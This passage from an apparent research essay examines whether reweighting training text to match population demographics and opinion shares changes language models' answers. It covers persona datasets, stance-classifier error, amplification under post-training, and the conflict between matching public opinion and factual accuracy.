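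| Census of 2024, everyone living in Korea | 1.42 |
| Census of 2024, Korean nationals living in Korea | 0.56 |

The dataset is the same in every row. The register includes Korean citizens who live abroad and leaves out foreign residents, while the full census does the reverse. The date of the population figures matters as much as who they count. People aged 70 and over make up 15.17% of the dataset. They were 15.20% of registered adults in January 2025 and 16.30% in April 2026, when NVIDIA released the dataset. A developer who looked only at the 2026 figures might blame the generator for a gap that arose because Korea's population had aged.

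All of these errors are small, and reweighting can remove them with little loss of effective sample size. Post-stratification reduced the distance from the April 2026 figures to zero, with weights between 0.87 and 1.24 and an effective sample of 99.8%. Raking, which needs only the separate totals for sex, age and province, reduced it from 1.81 to 0.73 points. Weighting shrinks the effective sample far less here than in the policy example because the dataset already nearly matched the population.

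A dataset can match on these three characteristics and still go wrong on others. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) compares the same Korean personas with official figures for education, marriage and work. Too many personas have university degrees, and the share who have never married is 9.3 percentage points too low. According to NVIDIA's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study each affect a persona's occupation independently. As a result, women's share of male-dominated occupations is two to three times the official figure. The share of graduates who operate plant and machinery differs between engineering and humanities by about 15 points in the official data, but by 1 point among the personas. Military service hardly varies with the personas' age, although Korea conscripts young men.

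These errors could affect the opinions a model expresses. If people's views on conscription depend on whether they have served, or their views on wages depend on their job, a model that writes in the voice of these personas would base those views on inaccurate biographies. Reweighting by sex, age and province does not correct these errors.

### Matched demographics and unmatched opinions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested whether personas with the right demographics have the right opinions. They drew 1,000 people for each US state from census data on age, sex, race and state, and asked language models to add detail in stages. The least detailed version had only the census characteristics, the next added facts such as income and occupation, and another added political affiliation and leisure interests. For the most detailed version,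 the model wrote a free-form description of each person. The researchers asked models how each persona would vote in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections.

The personas with only census characteristics came closest to the actual results. The more detail a model added, the further the simulated votes moved to the left. With Llama 3.1 70B, the most detailed personas gave the Democrats every state in a simulated 2024 election. The mix of ages, sexes and races stayed the same, so the added detail had changed the result. The pattern also appeared when one model wrote the personas and a different one answered for them. The more detailed personas were also more likely to prefer an environmentally friendly car, value the liberal arts over science and engineering, and choose *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

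The test measures how models answer on behalf of invented people, not how training on text in those people's voices affects a model. But it is strong evidence against assuming that invented people who match census figures will also match the population's opinions. The language model has to fill in everything the census leaves out, and in this experiment the political views it filled in differed from the country's.

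A developer could instead start from real people. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) describes a method that bases personas on real social media posts, then selects among them to fit a population. It selects them with importance weights like those in DSIR, along with optimal transport, the mathematics behind the Wasserstein distance. Across seven kinds of test, these personas matched human answers better than widely used persona sets did. But they all come from people who post on social media, so the weights can't add people who don't.

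The developer could also take each persona's opinions from a poll. If 25% of older people support the policy, a quarter of the older personas would support it, and the generated text would match the poll. But polls record little about people's reasons for their answers. When the model writes an essay against the policy in the voice of a 70-year-old, the arguments have to come from its earlier training text about why older people think as they do, and people under 40 may have written much of that text.

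## Whether models adopt the opinion shares in their training text

Suppose a developer reweights a corpus so that 47.5% of the documents about a policy support it, the same share as among the public. Users never see the corpus, so the reweighting matters only if the model's answers reflect that share. Under frequency matching, they should, at least before post-training.

Let *s* be the share of documents on an issue that support a policy, and *m* the share of the model's answers that do. A simple way to describe the link is a straight line:

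*m* = *a* + *b* × *s*

A model that fully adopts the shares has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. If *b* is above 1, the model exaggerates the differences in its training text, and if *b* is close to 0, reweighting hardly affects its answers. There is good evidence that *m* tends to be higher when *s* is higher, but much less evidence about the size of *b*.

### Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) compares models' opinions with those in their training text and those of the public. It uses an existing survey about 32 US Supreme Court cases, in which 1,500 to 2,158 Americans said whether they agreed with each decision. In one case, the Court ruled that states could not ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. About 54% of respondents agreed, including 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

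The researchers asked eight post-trained models each question 30 times. They then searched five public corpora for documents containing keywords from each case, and had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the decision, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly supportive). They used the average rating as the corpus's position.

Only two of the models, both from the Allen Institute's OLMo family, had trained on exactly one of these corpora, Dolma. Their answers correlated with Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57, where 1 is a perfect correlation, but did not correlate significantly with the survey respondents' answers. For both models, the first correlation was significantly stronger than the second.

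Other models fit this pattern less well. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a public corpus that resembles its training text, and at 0.48 with Democrats' opinions, but the difference could be due to chance. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public's opinions. GPT-4o correlated with Dolma and two other corpora, although OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training text. A correlation with Dolma is therefore weak evidence that a model learned its opinions from Dolma in particular.

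That is less surprising given how similar the corpora are. The opinions in Dolma, RedPajama and a third corpus, OSCAR, were much the same across the 32 cases, while those in C4 and the Pile differed somewhat. All five corpora differed from the public. Dolma's documents strongly supported the Court's decision to forbid employers from firing people for being gay, with an average rating of 4.75, and 83% of the public agreed with the Court. But on the Court's decision to allow lethal injection, the documents averaged 2.25, while 79% of the public agreed with it. Without such differences, the comparison couldn't show whether a model's answers followed the corpora or the public.

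The table converts the average rating to a percentage by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, but the result is not an opinion share. If 60 of 100 documents support a decision and 40 oppose it, the opinion share in support is 60%.

| Rating of each supporting document | Rating of each opposing document | Average rating | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 55% |
| 5 | 2 | 3.8 | 70% |
| 4 | 1 | 2.8 | 45% |

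The share of supporting documents is 60% in every row, but the converted figure ranges from 45% to 70%, depending on how strongly each side states its view. Xu and colleagues' method can show whether a model leans the same way as its corpus, but not whether it gives each answer as often as that answer appears in the corpus.

The ratings are also uncertain. A human annotator's ratings of 60 documents correlated with Llama's at 0.68. Llama was one of the eight models in the study, so if it tends to rate documents as closer to its own views than they are, the study would overstate how well Llama matches the corpora.

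### Left and right in pretraining text

Ceron and colleagues counted documents instead of averaging ratings. They took random samples from four pretraining datasets and two post-training datasets, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label covered both nonpolitical documents and political documents that took neither side.

| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Ratio |
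|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

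On average, only 5.4% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents leaned either way.

The ratios depend on the classifier, which missed a larger share of left-leaning documents than of right-leaning ones. On news articles that people had already labelled, its recall (the percentage of each group it found) was 59% for left-leaning articles and 75% for right-leaning ones. On a smaller set of documents from Dolma, its recall was 81% for left-leaning documents and 89% for right-leaning ones. Dividing each group's share by the recall for that group roughly corrects for the missed documents.

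| Correction to Dolma 3 | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.77 |
| Recall on news | 6.5% | 2.9% | 2.25 |
| Recall on Dolma documents | 4.7% | 2.4% | 1.94 |

This correction ignores neutral documents that the classifier mislabelled as political. About 94% of the corpus is neutral, so even a low error rate matters. If the classifier mislabelled 1% of the neutral documents and split them evenly between left and right, removing them would raise the uncorrected ratio from 1.77 to about 2.0. If it labelled all of that 1% as left-leaning, removing them would lower the ratio to about 1.3. The classifier mislabelled 14% of the neutral news articles, although neutral political news is much harder to classify than neutral text such as a recipe.

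Ceron and colleagues also checked their result against the documents' sources. In Dolma 3, 85% of the political documents from 94 popular US news sites came from left-leaning sites. This supports the direction of the skew, but 74 of the 94 sites were left-leaning.

These ratios don't measure how far a corpus is from public opinion, because the researchers didn't compare the documents with polls. Their counts for individual issues are a closer measure of the opinion share in the corpus, *C*(*a* | *q*). These are the counts for RefinedWeb.

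| Policy | Documents in favour | Documents against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 79% |
| Liberal society, such as minority rights | 2,044 | 641 | 76% |
| A larger welfare state | 658 | 310 | 68% |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 61% |
| Restricting migration | 234 | 280 | 46% |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | 43% |
| Restraining public spending | 287 | 689 | 29% |
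| Free markets | 397 | 1,153 | 26% |

The skew varies widely by topic. Documents divide almost evenly on migration, while nearly four in five favour more environmental protection. A developer who gave every right-leaning document the same extra weight could easily overcorrect on migration.

The researchers measured the models' positions using 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as one about free childcare. They asked about each statement 2,160 times, with varied wording and instructions. Across the eight issues, the models' positions correlated with those in their training text at 0.88 on average. The correlation was 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma 3, 0.88 for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, and 0.66 for Pythia and the Pile. This last correlation was not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

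### What a correlation leaves open

A correlation of 0.88 doesn't measure *b*, so it does not show that adoption is nearly full. The table shows three invented models trained on the same text.

| Issue | Documents in favour | Model A's answers in favour | Model B's | Model C's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 40% | 40% | 5% | 52% |
| Housing | 50% | 50% | 35% | 54% |
| Policing | 60% | 60% | 65% | 56% |
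| Farming | 70% | 70% | 95% | 58% |

All three models' answers have a correlation of exactly 1 with the opinion shares in the text, but only Model A, with *b* = 1, adopts those shares. Model B has *b* = 3 and almost never gives the minority answer on pensions or farming. Model C has *b* = 0.2, and most of its answers on pensions favour the policy that most documents oppose.

Errors by the stance classifier make *b* harder to estimate even when researchers measure shares. If the classifier mislabels 10% of supporting documents as opposing and 10% of opposing documents as supporting, a true share of 80% in favour produces a measured share of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. These errors move every measured share towards 50%, so a model that matched its text perfectly would appear to exaggerate it, with *b* = 1.25.

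A correlation across issues also doesn't show what would happen if a developer changed the share on one issue. Olmo's post-training data leaned the same way as its pretraining text, so either could have produced the finished model's positions. The base model had similar positions before post-training, which makes pretraining the more likely source, though base models answered less consistently. The positions in the four pretraining datasets were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. Falcon 2's positions would therefore probably correlate well with the Pile's too, although Falcon 2 wasn't trained on the Pile.

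### Variety in base models

Research on base models gives some indirect evidence about *b*. If a model produces common continuations too often and rare ones not often enough, it will tend to exaggerate majority opinions too. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tested three families of open models for this narrowing. They gave each model the first three to five tokens of a passage from its training corpus, had it write the next two to four, and compared how varied its continuations were with how varied the real ones were.

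Their main measure is roughly the number of clearly different continuations, after allowing for differences between the openings.

| Source of the continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Model, sampling from its own probabilities | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Model, leaving out the least likely tokens | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Model, always choosing the likeliest token | 219 | 176 | 179 |

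Even when the models sampled from their own probabilities, their continuations were 8% to 12% less varied than the training text. This suggests that base models slightly underrepresent less common text. But the continuations were only a few tokens long and continued general text, so they don't show whether the models dropped minority opinions or just unusual phrasing.

The way a developer generates answers had a larger effect. Suppose a base model gives "rise" a probability of 0.7 after "the retirement age should", matching its corpus, and gives one other word the remaining 0.3. If the developer always takes the most likely token, every answer is "rise". Developers often use a less extreme method, which raises each probability to the power 1 ÷ *T*, where *T* is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 0.5, "rise" gets 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. A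 developer who had matched both the corpus and the model's probabilities to a poll could therefore lose the match in the model's answers by changing one setting.

### Changing the mix

Only an experiment that changes the training text can show what reweighting does. Xu and colleagues cite an early example from 2023, in which Shangbin Feng and colleagues continued pretraining existing models on politically slanted text. This approach can show that the added text changes a model's opinions, but the model has already learned from a large corpus. The experiment with Chinese state media has the same limitation. Xu and colleagues point out that researchers rarely run such experiments on the initial pretraining, which is expensive.

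In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on either the Wikipedia or the Grokipedia versions of the same 52,304 articles. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. They then had simulated users with different politics argue with each copy. Without this extra training, models accepted left-leaning users' arguments more often than right-leaning users', even when both defended the same position. Training on a different encyclopedia could largely remove or reverse this gap.

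This is good evidence that the political character of training text matters, even when the topics stay the same. But the result can't be used to estimate *b*, because the researchers didn't set the share of each opinion in the articles, and they measured how readily a model accepts arguments, not how often it gives each opinion.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinion shares in their training data. They took OpinionQA questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and rewrote half of the questions in 25 ways each. They then made 11 versions of the training data, which paired one group's answer with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the questions. The wording of the questions was the same in every version.

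They trained three base models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each on these mixes. Every model first learned to imitate the example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then trained some models further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both. In DPO, a model learns from pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, it writes several answers and gets a higher reward for those that match the chosen group's.

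Liu and colleagues found that models usually exaggerated the imbalance between opinions in their training data. They recorded each model's most likely answer to every question and calculated how often it matched one group's majority instead of the other's. If 70% of the training examples gave the Democratic answer and 85% of the model's most likely answers were Democratic, they counted 15 points of amplification. On questions that the training data covered, supervised fine-tuning alone produced about 15 points of amplification on average.

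That figure doesn't show that the models' probabilities were more lopsided than the text. If a model matched a 70/30 mix exactly, it would give the Democratic answer a probability of 0.7 on every question. Its most likely answer would then always be Democratic, which would count as 30 points of amplification. Averaged over Liu and colleagues' eight uneven mixes, a perfect match could produce up to 25 points, more than they observed. The same issue affects *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, where tiny models preferred a consistent false answer in 85% of comparisons when it made up 70% of the text.

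Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities and still found amplification. But their second score compares a model with how each group actually answered Pew, not with the mix in the training data. Suppose a question has two answers, and 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans choose the first. A model trained on a 70/30 mix that gives the first answer a probability of 0.7 would get the maximum Democratic score of 1, which counts as 30 points of amplification. The experiment clearly shows that opinion shares in post-training data affect a model's answers, but the amplification scores don't give a reliable value for *b*.

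Training a model on mostly Democratic answers to some questions also made it give more Democratic answers to questions that weren't in the data. This effect grew as the mix moved from 30% to 70% and then levelled off. A developer who matched a corpus to poll results could therefore also change the model's opinions on questions that weren't polled, with no target for how far they should move.

### The same answer every time

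Liu and colleagues also measured the models' confidence in their answers. The score is 0 when a model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers and 1 when it puts it all on one. For a question with two answers, a 95/5 split scores about 0.7 and a 99/1 split about 0.9. The table averages amplification over the three models and the three ways of grouping respondents (party, education and religion).

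| Training | Average amplification | Confidence after an evenly balanced mix |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 15 points | Below 0.25 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 17 points | About 0.7 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 9 points | About 0.5 |
| Supervised, then GRPO, then DPO | 13 points | Nearly 0.8 |
| Supervised, then DPO, then GRPO | 4 points | Over 0.9 |

The models in the last row followed the mix most closely, but only when their answers were combined across questions. After training on a 60/40 mix, such a model might give the Democratic answer to about 60% of the questions and the Republican answer to the rest, and repeat the same answer nearly every time it was asked a given question. Distributional pluralism requires a model to give each answer to a question about as often as the public does, so a model can score well across questions and still fail completely on each one.

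The models in the first row were much less certain after balanced training, as expected if they had learned that each answer was right half the time. This fits frequency matching, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same penalty as pretraining. DPO and GRPO use different objectives, which do less to keep both answers likely. When models reasoned before answering, their answers across questions followed the mix more closely, but their confidence stayed close to 1 for every mix.

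### What post-training keeps

If a developer matched a pretraining corpus to the public, post-training could still change the resulting opinions. Liu and colleagues tested something similar by giving copies of Llama 3.1 8B different starting opinions, from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, and then training them again. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mix removed any starting preference, while DPO on an even mix left the models close to where they began. With supervised training followed by DPO and GRPO, four of the 11 Llama models and eight of the 11 OLMo 2 models never reached an even balance, whatever mix the last stage used.

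Some kinds of post-training could therefore preserve much of the effect of a matched corpus, while others could erase it with a few thousand examples. But the starting opinions in this test came from supervised fine-tuning on short multiple-choice questions. Opinions that a model learns from millions of web pages may be harder or easier to change.

In Ceron and colleagues' data, post-training mostly strengthened existing opinions. The example answers used to post-train Olmo 3 had significantly stronger positions than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues, and the model's correlation with its training data rose from about 0.91 to 0.96. Xu and colleagues found no significant link between the older OLMo models' opinions and their post-training data. But they had little relevant data, since one of the two post-training datasets had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and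 the other for only 10.

Opinions can also enter a model through text that takes no position. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite political preferences answer 5,000 questions from tests of mathematics, general knowledge or common sense, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up some of the political preferences of the models that wrote the answers, even when the answers were to primary school maths problems. Developers often train on text that other models wrote, and a stance classifier would label a maths answer in that text as neutral, so *C*(*a* | *q*) would not reflect this influence.

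Post-training may also move models away from what people think and do, towards what people approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared base models with their post-trained versions in 120 pairs. They used the models' probabilities to predict 10,050 decisions people had made in games with several rounds, such as whether to accept an offer when bargaining or trust a seller who had lied before. The base model predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

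The result reversed in simpler settings. Post-trained models won the comparison about four times as often as base models in single-round games, and about twice as often in choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people in these settings behave more as rational choice theory prescribes, whereas in longer games they retaliate and return favours.

This result comes from games rather than opinion polls, so it supports the point about opinions only by analogy. Suh and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Shapira and colleagues cite them as finding that, without further training, post-trained models were much worse than base models at predicting survey answers. If post-training makes a model worse at predicting the public's answers, a developer can't assume that the model will still give those answers in the right proportions.

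### An experiment that would settle the question

The most useful experiment would be to train the same model from scratch on several corpora with known opinion shares, and test it before and after post-training. Researchers could choose 20 policy issues and build five corpora in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the documents on an issue support the policy. Each issue would have a different share in each corpus, so that an issue with unusually persuasive arguments couldn't be mistaken for one with a high share. Everything else would stay the same, including the number of documents, their length and style, and when they appear in training. Training the model three times on each corpus, from different random starting points, would take 15 runs.

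The researchers would then have each base model continue open-ended text many times, sort the continuations by the position they take, and estimate *a* and *b* separately for each issue. They would use open-ended text because multiple-choice questions can fail with base models. Liu and colleagues couldn't measure their base models' opinions because the models chose the first answer listed for at least 94.9% of the questions.

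All the models would then go through the same post-training, and the researchers would estimate *a* and *b* again. Repeating this step with several methods would help, since DPO and supervised fine-tuning had such different effects. The researchers should also use some post-training data without political content and some that leans one way, to find out how easily a small amount of later text outweighs the corpus.

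| *b* in the base model | *b* after post-training | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 1 | Matching the corpus also matches the answers |
| Near 1 | Near 0 | Post-training determines the opinions |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Reweighting the corpus has little effect |
| Above 1 | Above 1 | The model exaggerates majorities in the text |

Small models would make the experiment affordable, but *b* might change with size, so the researchers would need to repeat it with at least one larger model. They could also test whether *b* is the same for every issue. If it is, a developer could correct for exaggeration by choosing the corpus share

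*s* = (*P* − *a*) ÷ *b*

where *P* is the share of the public in favour. With *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 2, a developer who wanted 70% of answers to favour a policy would need 60% of the documents to do so. The answers would match the public, but the corpus would not.

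## Whether matching opinions conflicts with factual accuracy

A model whose answers matched the public's would repeat the public's mistakes as well as its opinions. How much this matters depends on the question. Evidence can, at least in principle, settle questions of fact, such as whether crime rose last year. Questions of value, such as how much privacy to give up for less crime, depend on what people care about. Most policy questions, such as whether to raise the retirement age, involve both.

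Polls often ask about facts and opinions side by side. In October 2025, 49% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that there was more crime than a year earlier, and 49% called crime a serious problem, according to The Washington Times (2025). Crime statistics can disprove the first belief but not the second, because people can disagree about how much crime is too much.

### What a matched model would get wrong

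For Eurobarometer's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025), interviewers asked people in autumn 2024 whether each of ten statements about science was true. The table shows the EU results for four of the false statements. The last column assumes that a model matches the people who gave an answer and ignores those who said they didn't know.

| False statement | Said it was true | Said it was false | Didn't know | Matched model's wrong answers |
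|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world has more than 10 billion people | 46% | 42% | 12% | 52% |
| Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria | 39% | 53% | 8% | 42% |
| Climate change is mostly due to natural cycles | 35% | 58% | 7% | 38% |
| Commercial interests are hiding a cure for cancer | 34% | 55% | 11% | 38% |

When asked whether antibiotics work on viruses, a matched model would therefore answer yes about 40% of the time. Over all ten statements, it would be right about 67% of the time. A model that always gave the public's most common answer would get nine of the ten right, missing only the one about world population. Matching is less accurate here because it also reproduces the minority's errors.

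A separate target for each language would make some models much less accurate than others. In Sweden, 81% of people knew that antibiotics don't kill viruses, compared with 23% in Greece. The wrong answer was the most common one in 14 of the 27 EU countries.

The opinions a developer tries to match can change quickly, as beliefs about crime show. In October 2026, 46% of US adults told Gallup that crime had risen nationally over the past year, down from 77% in 2023, according to The Good Men Project's *Americans Increasingly See Crime Declining, but Fears of Scams Persist, Survey Finds*. But violent crime has been falling since 2022. KSL's *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* reports that the FBI recorded a 9.3% fall in 2025 and a further fall in the first half of 2026. A developer who had matched a corpus to the 2023 poll would have aimed for a model that said crime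 was rising in about three quarters of its answers on the subject.

Politics seems to explain much of the change in opinion. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that 90% of Republicans told Gallup crime was rising in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and just over half did in 2025, under Donald Trump. Democrats became more likely to think crime was rising over the same year.

Reweighting could also add errors to a corpus that is more accurate than the public. Suppose 95% of the documents that discuss antibiotics and viruses are right, because doctors and health agencies wrote most of them. To match the Europeans who gave an answer, a developer would have to count each wrong document 14 times as much as each right one. The target equation requires this if the question is on the list, though few supporters of matching would want it.

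### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov tested whether training filters out mistakes, whatever their share of the text. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, they all followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

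The obvious test is to check whether a model finds the correct solution more likely than a wrong one. But suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and divides the other 50% among five possible errors. The correct solution beats each error by 50% to 10%, although the model puts as much probability on being wrong as on being right. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced, an average of 12 per problem, and calculated

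*P*(correct) ÷ (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(wrong))

A model that matched the frequencies in its training text would score 50%, because each problem has one correct solution and one wrong one.

| Model size (parameters) | Score against random errors | Score against one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

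The largest of these models only modestly preferred correct solutions to random errors. The simpler test would have made this preference look far stronger, since the correct solution won 87.4% of those comparisons. The smaller models scored low because they had not learned the task well and spread probability over wrong solutions that never appeared in the text, not because they preferred errors.

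None of the models preferred the correct solutions to those that followed one false rule. The scores were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to assign higher probability to shorter text. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the scores rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast, scoring about 55% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against a false rule.

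When random errors outnumbered correct solutions four to one, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct solution 36.1%, compared with the 20% that frequency matching would give. Errors that followed a consistent false rule had no such disadvantage. Models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when the rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of comparisons when it supplied 80%.

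Shared misconceptions are plausibly more like the false rule than the random errors. People who get a sum wrong may write different numbers, but everyone who thinks antibiotics kill viruses makes the same mistake. If so, training wouldn't filter out such a mistake, and raising its share of the text would make it more common in the model's answers. This is an inference from the experiment, which didn't include public misconceptions.

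Krestnikov tested something closer to ordinary facts by swapping names in Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

A real corpus contains more evidence against a misconception than the corpora in these experiments did. Text about antibiotics also explains that many of them attack the walls of bacterial cells, which viruses don't have, so a capable model could detect the inconsistency. In the mathematics corpus, little apart from the correct solutions contradicted the false rule. But one false rule of a different kind, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem, did slightly worse than the correct solutions, and Krestnikov can't fully explain why. He makes no claims about commercial models.

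### What is true and what sounds true

TruthfulQA, a test published in 2022, used questions written to draw out popular misconceptions and showed that language models repeat them. It is now useful mainly as history, but the problem hasn't entirely gone away.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether base models distinguish what is true from what merely sounds true. They showed a model obvious examples, each labelled true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then asked it about surprising truths and common misconceptions. For instance, a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, but a model that had only learned to recognise what sounds plausible would call this false.

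Repeating the test on copies of Olmo 3 saved at different points in pretraining showed that the model switched back and forth between following the truth and following what sounded true, rather than improving steadily. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. A similar test used a series of sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum whose answer broke the pattern. The larger Olmo model's accuracy on this test fell from 81% to zero and recovered within about 40 billion tokens.

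Wen and colleagues suspect that the text in each stretch of training determines which habit a model follows, and they found that choosing the text carefully can make a model more stable. Repeating a misconception more often could make a model more likely to state it as fact, but they didn't test that. Their results mainly suggest that a developer can't rely on more pretraining to correct the errors reweighting adds.

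### Whether accuracy leans left

Selecting for accuracy might also change a model's politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They trained three sizes of base model on each of four datasets, for 12 cases in total. The datasets were TruthfulQA, science exam questions, claims checked against Wikipedia, and very simple facts and falsehoods that other models had generated.

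The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 cases, the left-leaning statements got a higher average score, and the larger models usually leaned further left. The left lean was strongest on labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

Nobody can deduce the right policy on unions from facts about chemistry, so the result needs an explanation other than truth itself leaning left. If truth did lean left, a developer would have to choose between accuracy and political balance. The researchers tested two other explanations. The first was that the datasets contained political content. They found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. The second was that true statements and left-leaning ones shared a style.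 To check this, they trained a much simpler model that used only sequences of three words. It showed a similar lean on the generated facts but no clear relationship on the other three datasets.

The lean may have come from the base models instead. Fulay and colleagues used Pythia, and Ceron and colleagues found that its pretraining corpus has far more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) supports this explanation. It found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, even when both had the same further training. That work studied values in general, so it doesn't prove that Pythia's political lean carried over. Training the same reward models to prefer false statements would help test this, because the lean should reverse if rewarding truth caused it and persist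 if it came from pretraining.

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that any model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. He says some false beliefs, such as climate change denial, are more common on the far right, so an honest model will contradict the right more often. This is plausible for those beliefs. He also says the left emphasises preventing harm and treating people fairly, but this concerns values, not factual accuracy. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues in support, but they left open the cause of the left lean they found, and it was strongest on a topic where scientific consensus can't explain it.

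A later study found that a model's political bias can make it less accurate. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, collected findings, such as whether a policy raised or lowered employment, from leading economics and finance journals. They selected 878 findings where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, and where the published result agreed with one side. The published result matched the interventionist expectation in 58% of these cases and the free-market expectation in 42%.

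The researchers asked 20 models to predict each finding. Seventeen were more accurate when the finding fitted the interventionist expectation. On average, the models correctly predicted 70.3% of those findings and 59.8% of those that fitted the free-market expectation. The gap was almost as large when the researchers compared questions of similar difficulty. It was widest in healthcare, at 20 points, and was 1 point in trade. Two Claude models were slightly more accurate on the free-market findings.

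Frequency matching could explain much of this gap without any political preference. Suppose a model knows the answer to 30% of the questions and guesses on the rest, choosing the interventionist answer 58% of the time and the free-market answer 42% of the time, in line with the published findings. It would get about 71% of the interventionist findings right and 59% of the free-market ones, very close to the real averages. But its mistakes would divide evenly between the two directions, and 15 of the 20 models made more mistakes in the interventionist direction. Some political lean probably remains, but a model can get one side's correct findings wrong more often simply because they are less common.

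These studies suggest that a developer who trains for accuracy should separately check the model's output for political bias, especially when selling to the US government, which asks for both truth-seeking and neutrality. The studies don't show that accurate text has to be left-wing.

### Matching only questions of value

Supporters of matching could answer the problem of factual errors by proposing that the developer match the public on questions of value and rely on evidence for questions of fact. Many people would probably approve. In the Eurobarometer survey, 70% said decisions about science and technology should rest mainly on experts' advice, and 28% preferred to follow what most people think.

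This reply works well for clear cases. The list should include the importance of tradition but not the effect of antibiotics on viruses. Someone still has to sort the questions, though, and many of the most disputed topics involve both facts and values.

Disagreement about whether a country should raise its minimum wage is partly factual and partly about values. People disagree about whether a higher wage would lead employers to hire fewer workers, which Lee and colleagues use as an example of a question where the two sides expect different results. Free-market economists emphasise the extra cost of labour, while interventionists expect higher pay to increase spending or help employers find suitable workers. The answer could also depend on the size of the increase and on local wages. Even if everyone agreed that an increase would raise pay for a million people and put 20,000 others out of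 work, they could still disagree about whether it was worth it.

A developer might match the training text to public opinion on a policy question but not on the related factual question. Suppose 75% of the documents support an increase, compared with 60% of the public. The claim that an increase would lead to job losses appears in 10% of the supporting documents and 80% of the opposing ones, or about 28% of all documents. Reweighting the documents to match the public on the policy question raises that share to 38%. The model is then trained on a different balance of factual claims, even though the evidence about jobs hasn't changed.

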